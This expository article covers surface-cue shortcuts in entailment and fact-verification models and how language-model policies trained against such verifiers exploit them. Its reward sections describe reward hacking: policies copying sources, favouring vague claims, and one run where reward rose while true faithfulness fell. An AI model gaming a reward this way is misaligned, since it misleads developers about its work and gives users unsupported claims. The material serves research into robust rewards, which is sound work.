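# Shortcuts in entailment and fact-verification models, and how a policy trained against them exploits them

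## How an entailment model becomes a reward

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. When the premise is a piece of evidence and the hypothesis is a claim, an NLI model can check whether the evidence supports the claim, but not whether the claim is true. Developers use the scores of such models to evaluate text written by language models and, increasingly, as rewards for training them. Many of these NLI models rely partly on surface cues, such as words that the claim shares with the evidence, stock phrasing, or the word "not". A language model in training tends to produce more of whatever raises its reward, which can include these cues.

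### The task and its labels

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their data writers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors." It neither entails nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs may be old and there may be no stick, so the label is neutral. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Similarly, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat.

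Claim verification involves the same judgement, but the system must first search for evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set the usual format, in which a system receives a claim, looks for evidence in Wikipedia and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives the example of a claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books, which the dataset marks as refuted because Wikipedia places her in American ones. The distinctions between the labels are not always clear. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. One could dispute the label on the Rogue claim by the same reasoning.

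A verifier is any model that scores whether evidence supports a claim. It may be an NLI classifier, a smaller model trained specifically for fact-checking, or a general language model prompted for the task. The prompts often use almost the same labels as NLI. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), one such prompt has a judge model label each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported or contradictory. A fourth label covers sentences that need no evidence, such as "Enjoy your fruit!"

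### Sentences written to order

Most of the cues come from how researchers produced the training data. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The resulting corpus has 570,152 pairs, split about evenly among the three labels. The workers' sentences were short, averaging 8.3 tokens (roughly, words) compared with 14.1 for the original captions. A few workers reused the same sentence for many different captions, and the researchers had to warn against this in the guidance.

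SNLI covers only scenes that someone could photograph. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a broader dataset of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Its 387 workers followed nearly the same method as SNLI's, reading a line of text and writing one sentence to fit each label.

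FEVER is larger in scope but had far fewer annotators, 50 in all. They wrote single-fact claims based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Then they altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, substituting a similar or a dissimilar entity or relation, and making them more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled the 185,445 resulting claims and recorded the evidence. In trials, most annotators could not negate claims except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use. The redesign evidently did not solve the problem. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites a 2019 study by Schuster and colleagues in which negation was so strongly associated with the "refuted" label that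 a system given only the claim did as well as one that also had the evidence.

A worker who has to write a "definitely false" caption, with many more captions to come, has good reason to settle on a formula. The examples in the SNLI instructions already suggest some. The true caption generalises (dogs become animals, a field becomes outdoors), the possible one adds a detail (a stick), and the false one changes the activity. A model trained on half a million such pairs can learn the relation between the sentences' meanings, the writers' habits, or a mixture of the two. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the verifier's training data and that the verifier uses in place of the meaning.

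Ordinary quality control does not detect labels that can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of SNLI, individual labels matched the majority label in 89% of cases. That agreement is good evidence that the labels are right, but it has no bearing on whether they can be guessed this way.

### From a score to a reward

Researchers began using NLI models to check machine-written text in work on summarization. A faithful summary should follow from its source article, so the article can serve as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the early results as disappointing and attributes them to the differences between NLI data and news articles and to the models' reliance on word overlap. Later classifiers performed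 well enough for developers to train policies against them.

The training works as a loop around the policy, which is the language model whose behaviour the developer wants to change. A system that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built at Meta has all the stages:

1. The policy receives a question and writes a long answer.
2. A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, splits the answer into separate claims.
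3. A web search collects evidence for each claim.
4. Llama-3.3-70B, now in the role of verifier, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. A formula combines the verdicts into one number.
6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy so that answers with high numbers become more likely.

The verifier is based on VeriScore, an older evaluation tool that needed about two minutes per answer. The parallel version takes less than five seconds, which is fast enough to run inside the training loop. Many systems leave out a stage. When the task supplies the evidence, as in summarization, the system doesn't need to search for it, and some verifiers score whole sentences or whole texts without splitting them into claims.

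The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of verifier. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, score the whole summary at once:

r = log P(entailment | article, summary)

The policy's reward is the natural logarithm of the entailment probability, given only at the end of the summary. The logarithm heavily penalizes summaries that the entailment model confidently rejects. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the reward by 3.9, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.7.

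For longer answers it is more common to count. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, study the share of supported sentences, or support rate:

R = (number of sentences with verifier score ≥ κ) / (number of sentences)

Here κ is the threshold above which a sentence counts as supported. An answer with eight supported sentences out of ten earns 0.8. An answer whose sentences are all supported earns 1.0, whether it has one sentence or ten.

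Both formulas treat a sentence that the evidence contradicts much like one that it merely fails to mention. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, separate the two cases with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(entailment) + w₂ · P(neutral) + w₃ · P(contradiction)

They set w₃ far below zero, give each sentence the best score it gets from any evidence snippet, and average over the sentences. This reward guides a search among candidate answers at the time of use and does not train the policy, but a developer could also train on it. The large penalty for contradiction can favor vague sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1, −0.1 and −5. A definite sentence with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 scores 0.18. A vaguer one with 0.40, 0.58 and 0.02 scores 0.24, although the verifier gives it a much lower probability of entailment. Since only the best snippet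 counts, a sentence that one source contradicts can still score well if another source supports it.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term in training. It rewards entailment minus contradiction as one of several components meant to stop a model from giving way to a user's authority. The premise is an answer the model gave without pressure, so the component measures consistency with that answer rather than with evidence.

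### How the score changes the policy

Policy gradient methods turn the number into a change in the model. The policy π samples an answer y to a prompt x, the verifier and the formula give it a score, and the algorithm compares the score with what it expected. The difference is the advantage, A. The update then follows

∇J = E[ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where J is the expected reward and ∇ denotes the direction in which the model's parameters should move to increase a quantity. In words, the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The verifier enters only through A. The update contains no information about why an answer scored well, so it cannot separate a good sentence from a sentence with a helpful cue.

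Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the variant that most of the recent systems use, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the expected reward. It subtracts this mean from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 receive advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78 give the same advantages. When the sampled answers are otherwise equal, a small difference in the verifier's scores can therefore affect training as much as a large one. The Meta system leaves out the division, so small differences in reward produce small advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that when rewards are pass or fail and success is rare, GRPO reinforces successes more strongly than it penalises failures. If one answer in ten passes,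 it receives an advantage of +3 and each of the others about −0.33. This is useful when the passing answer is a real success. GRPO also gives every word of an answer the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the reward.

Nearly all of these systems add a brake, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). *Only Say What You Know* (2026) writes out the standard objective, which is to maximise

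E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref is usually the model from which training started. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy now makes them than the starting model did. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets it go after the reward. Pham and colleagues use 0.04. Mohsin and colleagues settled on 0.2, after lower values had made the policy collapse. The penalty charges for distance alone, and a move towards better-supported writing costs as much as an equally long move towards a cue. It also makes a habit cheap to expand if the starting model already has it.

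### Where the reward and the goal part ways

Rewards of this kind are already in use, including in sensitive fields. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trains a medical question-answering agent with GRPO and scores each claim by the probability, according to an NLI model, that the sources it cites entail it. If a single claim falls below the threshold, the agent loses all credit for a correct answer and receives a penalty. Each search also lowers the reward, because citing many sources per claim makes it more likely that one of them will trivially support it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward that includes the share of claims faithful to the model's own written reasoning. By October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had compared several methods of this general type.

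That comparison contains a clear case of a reward gap, a set of outputs to which the verifier gives more, or less, reward than the designer's real goal would. One of the methods, FactGRPO, computes its reward from the numbers of supported and total claims, with a relevance term that contributes little. A true statement that does not address the question therefore earns as much as one that does. If a policy raises its measured reward through such a gap while the real goal stagnates or suffers, that is reward hacking. (Pham and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to what the policy does, for example when it copies from its sources. In the terms used here that is reward hacking, and a shortcut is a property of the verifier.)

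FactGRPO's gap comes from the reward formula. The verifier correctly accepts the off-topic statements, which are true and supported by the evidence. A shortcut creates a different gap, in which the verifier accepts a claim that the evidence does not support. A more accurate verifier closes only the second gap.

### A fixed test and a moving target

Developers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed test set. SNLI's 10,000 test pairs use no captions from the training data, which guards against memorisation. But the same pool of workers wrote the training and test hypotheses under the same instructions, so a cue that predicts the label in training tends to predict it in the test set too, and a verifier that uses the cue scores higher.

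The texts a policy writes change during training, which can lower the accuracy of a fixed verifier. If a verifier always misclassifies one type of sentence, which makes up 5% of the test set, and is right about everything else, its test accuracy is 95%. If training then leads the policy to write that type of sentence half of the time, the verifier's accuracy on the policy's output is 50%.

A verifier's reliability can depend on which model wrote the text it checks, as Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Correctness*. They trained a verifier on examples from a search agent called Search-R1 to decide whether an agent's reasoning makes proper use of the documents it has just retrieved. On 100 examples, the verifier agreed with one researcher's hand labels 91% of the time. They then compared it with a stronger judge model on the output of several agents. For a standard Search-R1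 agent answering questions from the Natural Questions set, the two agreed in 88% of cases. Agreement fell to 73% for a variant that had been trained with an extra reward for correct formatting and answered about as many questions correctly. The verifier approved 34% of this variant's reasoning steps, and the judge only 24%. Neither agent had been trained against the verifier, so the drop did not come from optimization against it, and agreement was higher for some other agents. Training a policy against the verifier also favours the texts that the verifier overrates.

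Zhou and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward, and report that the policy learned to hack it when the reward applied from the first step. Their evidence for this is weaker. Compared with a run that phased the reward in, this run had a higher faithfulness score (0.77 against 0.70) and a lower share of correct answers (43.3% against 44.7%). That share was still no worse than the 43.1% of the agent without any faithfulness reward. These results could reflect hacking or an ordinary trade-off between faithfulness and correctness.

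For open text, nobody can compute the true value of what the verifier estimates. Without that value, Arunkumar V (2026) argues in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or hacking the verifier. The paper uses an artificial task in which models explain decisions under formal access rules and cite their reasons, so a program can calculate the true value. In a run with one flawed verifier, the reward ended at 0.94, while true faithfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.67 on 96 held-out episodes. The sample is small, and access rules are very different from news summaries or medical advice. Still, the run would have looked successful to a developer who saw only the reward.

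## Shared words taken as proof of entailment

A claim that follows from a piece of evidence usually repeats some of its words, so a verifier can get many pairs right by looking for shared words and ignoring how they fit together. The lexical-overlap heuristic, the extreme version of this, treats a claim as entailed if all of its words appear in the evidence. It is often right, as when it accepts "The actor paid the judge" on the evidence of "The judge was paid by the actor". But it also accepts "The doctor paid the actor" on the evidence of "The doctor was paid by the actor", even though the actor paid the doctor.

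In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied this heuristic and two special cases of it. A model using the subsequence heuristic treats any unbroken run of words from the evidence as entailed, so it accepts "The actor danced" given "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the constituent heuristic does this only when the run forms a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, so it accepts "The artist slept" given "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

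Some of these errors look contrived, but others would be easy to make in a summary. The researchers' examples include claims that drop "said that" or "probably" from the evidence. A summary that does the same presents somebody's statement or guess as fact.

### Why the training data favour the heuristic

McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in the MultiNLI training set that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. In 133 of the 261 lexical-overlap counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can learn a separate rule for those and keep the heuristic for everything else.

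A model that labels every full-overlap pair as entailment is therefore correct on 89% of them. It mislabels only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs, or less than 0.07%, so correcting these errors would barely improve its performance on the training set.

Pairs with partial overlap are far more common and show the same trend. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched a balanced sample of 5,000 MultiNLI pairs for surface patterns that predict the label. Among pairs with more than 50% word overlap, 54% were entailments, compared with a third of the whole sample.

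The heuristic doesn't seem to come from pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested BERT, a widely used pre-trained model, on NLI before training it on the task. Among full-overlap pairs, it correctly classified 57.5% of the entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments, so it showed little preference for either answer. After training on a few dozen examples, the figures were 98% and 3%. MultiNLI has only about one full-overlap counterexample per 1,500 pairs, and few full-overlap pairs of any kind, so a sample this small would often contain none. BERT probably extrapolated from partial overlap.

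Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, give more direct evidence, from a larger model, that training data can instil the heuristic. They trained Llama-2-7B on machine-written pairs selected so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. The model's accuracy on full-overlap pairs that were not entailments fell towards zero. Machine-written pairs without this selection did not consistently have this effect, although full overlap was more than twice as common among their entailments as among MultiNLI's.

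### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether trained models use the heuristics. HANS is a challenge set, a test set on which a given shortcut yields wrong answers. Its sentences are new, whereas earlier stress tests added irrelevant words to existing hypotheses. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates.

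HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model cannot reject a claim for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". When a template depends on how a particular verb behaves, that verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" may suggest that the actor did not help the judge, but the actor may have helped too.

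The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in order, SPINN takes a grammatical analysis of each sentence as input, and BERT is pre-trained. Each HANS column in the table gives two accuracies (in percent), the first for cases where the heuristic gives the right answer and the second for cases where it gives the wrong one.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
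|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy throughout, but the models scored far below that on the counterexamples because they predicted "entailment" almost every time. Decomposable Attention has no information about word order, so it could not detect swapped words, but ESIM did no better on them even though it has that information.

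BERT's average scores combine subcases with very different results. It rejected about half of the claims taken from a clause after "if" or "unless", 22% of those taken from a clause after a verb such as "said", 8% of those that dropped an adverb such as "probably", and none of those that only swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the grammar for this, because an earlier study had found it good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. They attribute the failures mostly to MultiNLI, because training on it does little to make a model use that knowledge.

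Sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced" are difficult for people too, but the Mechanical Turk workers tested on HANS did not show the models' bias towards "entailment". They did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), and averaged 76% overall, after more than half of them were excluded for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

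### Training on the counterexamples

The obvious remedy is to add the missing counterexamples to the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the same 30 templates, about 8% of MultiNLI's size. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on almost every part of HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

A model could achieve this by memorising the templates, so the researchers ran five more experiments, each time withholding six subcases from training and testing on those six. BERT often performed well on the withheld subcases. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on sentences with the subject and object swapped, and from 22% to 98% on clauses after verbs such as "said".

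The added data removed one shortcut but gave BERT another, which showed up in its handling of passive sentences. When the researchers left false passive claims out of the added data but kept the true ones, BERT accepted every false one. When they left out the true claims but kept the false ones, it rejected every true one, including the kind it had always accepted before the extra training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second case BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. The same explanation, with the labels reversed, fits the first case.

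The benefit outside HANS was also uneven. An existing dataset contains sentences that compare two things, where reversing the comparison makes the claim false. BERT's accuracy on the false claims rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred runs of the same model

The BERT scores in the table come from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

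The 100 models scored almost the same on MultiNLI, between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the counterexamples to the lexical-overlap heuristic, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. When the subject and object were exchanged, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. The original study's 16% was one draw from a wide distribution, so its comparisons between architectures also deserve some caution.

A standard test score therefore doesn't show which shortcut a verifier has learned. Of two of these models with nearly the same MultiNLI score, one could accept 95% of the false full-overlap claims in HANS and the other 45%. Used as rewards, they would give high rewards to different sentences. Retraining a verifier with the same code and data could change the reward in the same way while barely changing the MultiNLI score.

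Retraining until a good run turns up would not fix every error, because some hardly varied between runs. No run got more than 4% of the false passive claims right. All 100 models also got the same 526 pairs wrong in the MultiNLI development set, which the researchers used for testing. Some of these pairs have doubtful labels, but others are clear cases of misleading overlap. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses, and 12 of its 13 words come from the premise.

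### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) state their main finding in their title, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They trained two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on MultiNLI and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data. Each figure below is the median of six runs, in percent.

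| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

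Between the first and sixth passes, RoBERTa-base improved by 67 points on the counterexamples but by just 1.2 points on MultiNLI. A developer watching only the MultiNLI score might have stopped after one pass.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic as the gap between the last two columns. BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but much of that drop came from the model beginning to reject valid claims. Its average over the two columns rose only from about 50% to 53%, which is still close to guessing. The gains of BERT-large and RoBERTa-base are more convincing.

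Other results on training length are less encouraging. Rajaee and colleagues compared three training passes with 20 and tested on the counterexamples to all three heuristics. BERT-base rose from 29% to 33%, and RoBERTa-base stayed at 48%. Most of the benefit may come in the first few passes, or the subsequence and constituent errors may be harder to remove. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained the base models for up to five passes and got 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa on all of HANS, including both true and false claims.

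The step from base to large is small by current standards, and many verifiers are now general language models. Some newer models still make errors on HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses HANS to test Llama and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI. Its method raises their scores mainly on the non-entailments, so ordinary training had left errors there. This is only weak evidence about how a large model performs when prompted as a judge without any NLI training.

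### A false claim made of true words

Suppose a policy is given the evidence "The hospital sued the insurer after the auditor resigned" and might write any of three claims. Overlap here is the fraction of a claim's distinct words that also appear in the evidence.

| Claim | Does it follow? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sued the insurer. | Yes | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| The insurer sued the hospital. | No | 4/4 = 1.00 |
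| The hospital took an insurance company to court. | Yes | 2/8 = 0.25 |

A verifier that scored claims only by word overlap would give 1 to both the copied claim and the swapped one, and 0.25 to the paraphrase. With a threshold of 0.5, the support rate would be 1 for an answer consisting of the false, swapped claim and 0 for an answer consisting of the true paraphrase.

Real verifiers are less crude, but they can produce the same ranking. Rajaee and colleagues sorted the pairs in SNLI by overlap and tested models trained on MultiNLI on them. BERT accepted 87% of the full-overlap pairs that were not entailments, but only 65% of the true entailments with an overlap between 0.2 and 0.4, the range of the paraphrase above. For RoBERTa the figures were 82% and 79%. On this evidence, a false claim built entirely from the source's words was more likely to pass than a true claim in mostly different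 words. Full-overlap non-entailments are rare in SNLI and some are noisy, so the exact rates are uncertain.

BERT's false acceptances were concentrated at full overlap. When overlap was just short of full, between 0.8 and 1, it wrongly accepted only 17% of the non-entailments. A single new word may be enough to make BERT reject many false claims, although it did not do so in the example of the two horses. BERT's acceptance of true claims fell more gradually, from nearly 100% at full overlap to 56% when overlap was below 0.2 but not zero.

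Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether overlap itself affects the verdict. They had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to reduce the overlap while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. The predicted probability of entailment dropped by 11 to 15 points on average. Rewriting changes other things too, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of overlap. A human reviewer checked 50 rewritten NLI pairs and judged that 45 had kept their label.

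These results all concern classifiers judging fixed sentences. A policy in training can exploit the verifier's error only if it sometimes writes claims like the one about the insurer suing the hospital. If it does, it can be rewarded for unsupported claims that a verifier sensitive to word order would reject.

If a policy instead copies "The hospital sued the insurer" from the evidence, the claim is supported, and even the best possible verifier would accept it. A good HANS score therefore offers no protection against policies that learn to copy. A verifier that relies on word overlap does encourage copying, though, because it scores accurate paraphrases too low. Whether copying is a problem depends on what the designer wanted from the answer.

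The copied words must still mean what they meant in the source. If the evidence had been "The auditor denied that the hospital sued the insurer", the claim "The hospital sued the insurer" would still be copied word for word, but the evidence would not support it.

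## Cues in the claim that work without the evidence

A claim-only cue is a feature of the claim that predicts the label without the evidence. If photo captions containing the word "sleeping" are nearly always false, a model can reject any such caption without knowing what the photo shows. Word overlap, by contrast, is a relation between the claim and the evidence, so a verifier needs both texts to use it.

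Researchers look for such cues by deleting the premise from every pair in a dataset and training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They then compare its accuracy with the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The correct label normally depends on the premise, so a classifier that does much better than the majority-class rate must have found something in the hypotheses that correlates with the labels, whether a habit of the writers or a fact about the world.

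### Hypotheses without premises

Two groups ran this test on NLI data at about the same time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for new genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

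Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six, it beat the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, twice the majority rate, and about 55% on MultiNLI. These are the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a given label. The relative gains were smaller on the other eight, where people judged existing sentence pairs or a program converted data from another task. On four of those eight, the classifier gave the most common label every time.

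Some of the gains come from what the hypotheses say or how a program generated them, rather than from crowd workers' habits. One converted dataset contains hypotheses about the participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The classifier, which saw only the hypothesis, scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result for a system that also had the premise (80.6%). In almost any context, "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. In another dataset, a program had replaced single words with supposed paraphrases, which produced ungrammatical false hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". Of the sampled sentences that the classifier labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those that were not entailed.

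### What the writers did

Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that the writing task leaves in the data. In SNLI they found the formulas that the example in the workers' instructions suggests, and some others:

- Entailed hypotheses use general words, such as "instrument" for a guitar, and replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least".
- Neutral hypotheses add a purpose, a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". "Because" and "favorite" are typical words.
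- Contradictions often contain a negation, or put everybody to sleep, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is another common cue, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. A writer can produce an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, but adding a detail to make a neutral one takes extra words.

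Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label takes only counting. Poliak and colleagues use the share of a word's appearances that carry the label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares this share with how common the label is overall:

PMI = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. "Sleeping" appears in 100 of them, 88 of which are contradictions, and "hibernating" appears in five, all contradictions. The last column gives local mutual information (LMI), which is PMI multiplied by the share of all hypotheses that contain the word and have the label.

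| Word | Hypotheses | Contradictions | p(contradiction given word) | PMI | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.028 |
| hibernating | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.002 |

The first two measures rank "hibernating" higher, although it could help a classifier on only five sentences. LMI ranks "sleeping" far higher. Gururangan and colleagues handle rare words differently, by adding 100 to every count before computing PMI.

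The counts in the table are invented, but Poliak and colleagues do report 0.88 for "sleeping" in SNLI. They also report 0.93 for "tall" as a sign of neutral and 0.90 for "instrument" as a sign of entailment. Even the most predictive words are not very frequent. A claim-only classifier reaches 67% by combining many weak cues, so deleting a short list of suspicious words from a dataset would not remove the problem. Gururangan and colleagues also warn against discarding all the pairs that a claim-only classifier gets right. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

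### Claims without evidence

Fact-verification data have the same weakness, including a link between negation and the "refuted" label in FEVER. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims alone and got 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the most common label. This was about eight points below the leading system that used evidence.

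Thorne and Vlachos (2020) tested RoBERTa with and without the evidence in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*. The model scored 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with both claim and evidence. Guessing would score about 33%, so the claim alone accounts for roughly half of the model's improvement over guessing. When they left out the "not enough info" claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. Guessing would then score about 50%, so the claim's share of the improvement rose to about 70%.

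Some of this could be knowledge of the world, since the claims are about real people and places. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. General knowledge of words therefore added only about three points, and most of the advantage over guessing came from regularities in FEVER itself.

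The pattern is more extreme in other datasets for checking political and news claims. On two of them, LIAR-PLUS and MultiFC, Thorne and Vlachos found that RoBERTa did slightly better without the second text than with it. However, the second text in these datasets isn't really evidence. The claims also come from public life, and they attribute the cues in them to political viewpoints rather than to annotators' formulaic wording.

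### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues built a test set, FEVER Symmetric, on which the claim alone is useless. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stand in the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact. Each claim then goes with each piece of evidence, which gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
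|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim in the set appears once with each label, so any word or phrase in the claims occurs with "supported" exactly half the time. The set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

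Three models trained on FEVER did badly on the newly written pairs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. NSMN, the leading system in a FEVER competition, fell from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.7%. ESIM fell from 80.8% to 55.9%, and BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%.

The drop can reflect reliance on pre-trained knowledge as well as claim-only cues. The new evidence often contradicts reality, so a model that relied on what it learned about Tim Roth in pre-training would also fail. The model neglects the evidence in both cases, but the remedies may differ. The size of the drop also varies between experiments. Thorne and Vlachos used 1,420 symmetric pairs, about half of them for testing, and their untreated models did better, with BERT scoring 74.8% and RoBERTa 78.3%, compared with 86.9% and 88.1% on FEVER.

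### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers can now have a language model write training pairs instead of paying crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this removes the cues. They gave three language models the instructions SNLI's workers had received and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained two claim-only classifiers on each set, BERT and Naive Bayes, a much simpler method based only on word counts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, alongside results for the human-written hypotheses for the same premises.

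| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70B | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

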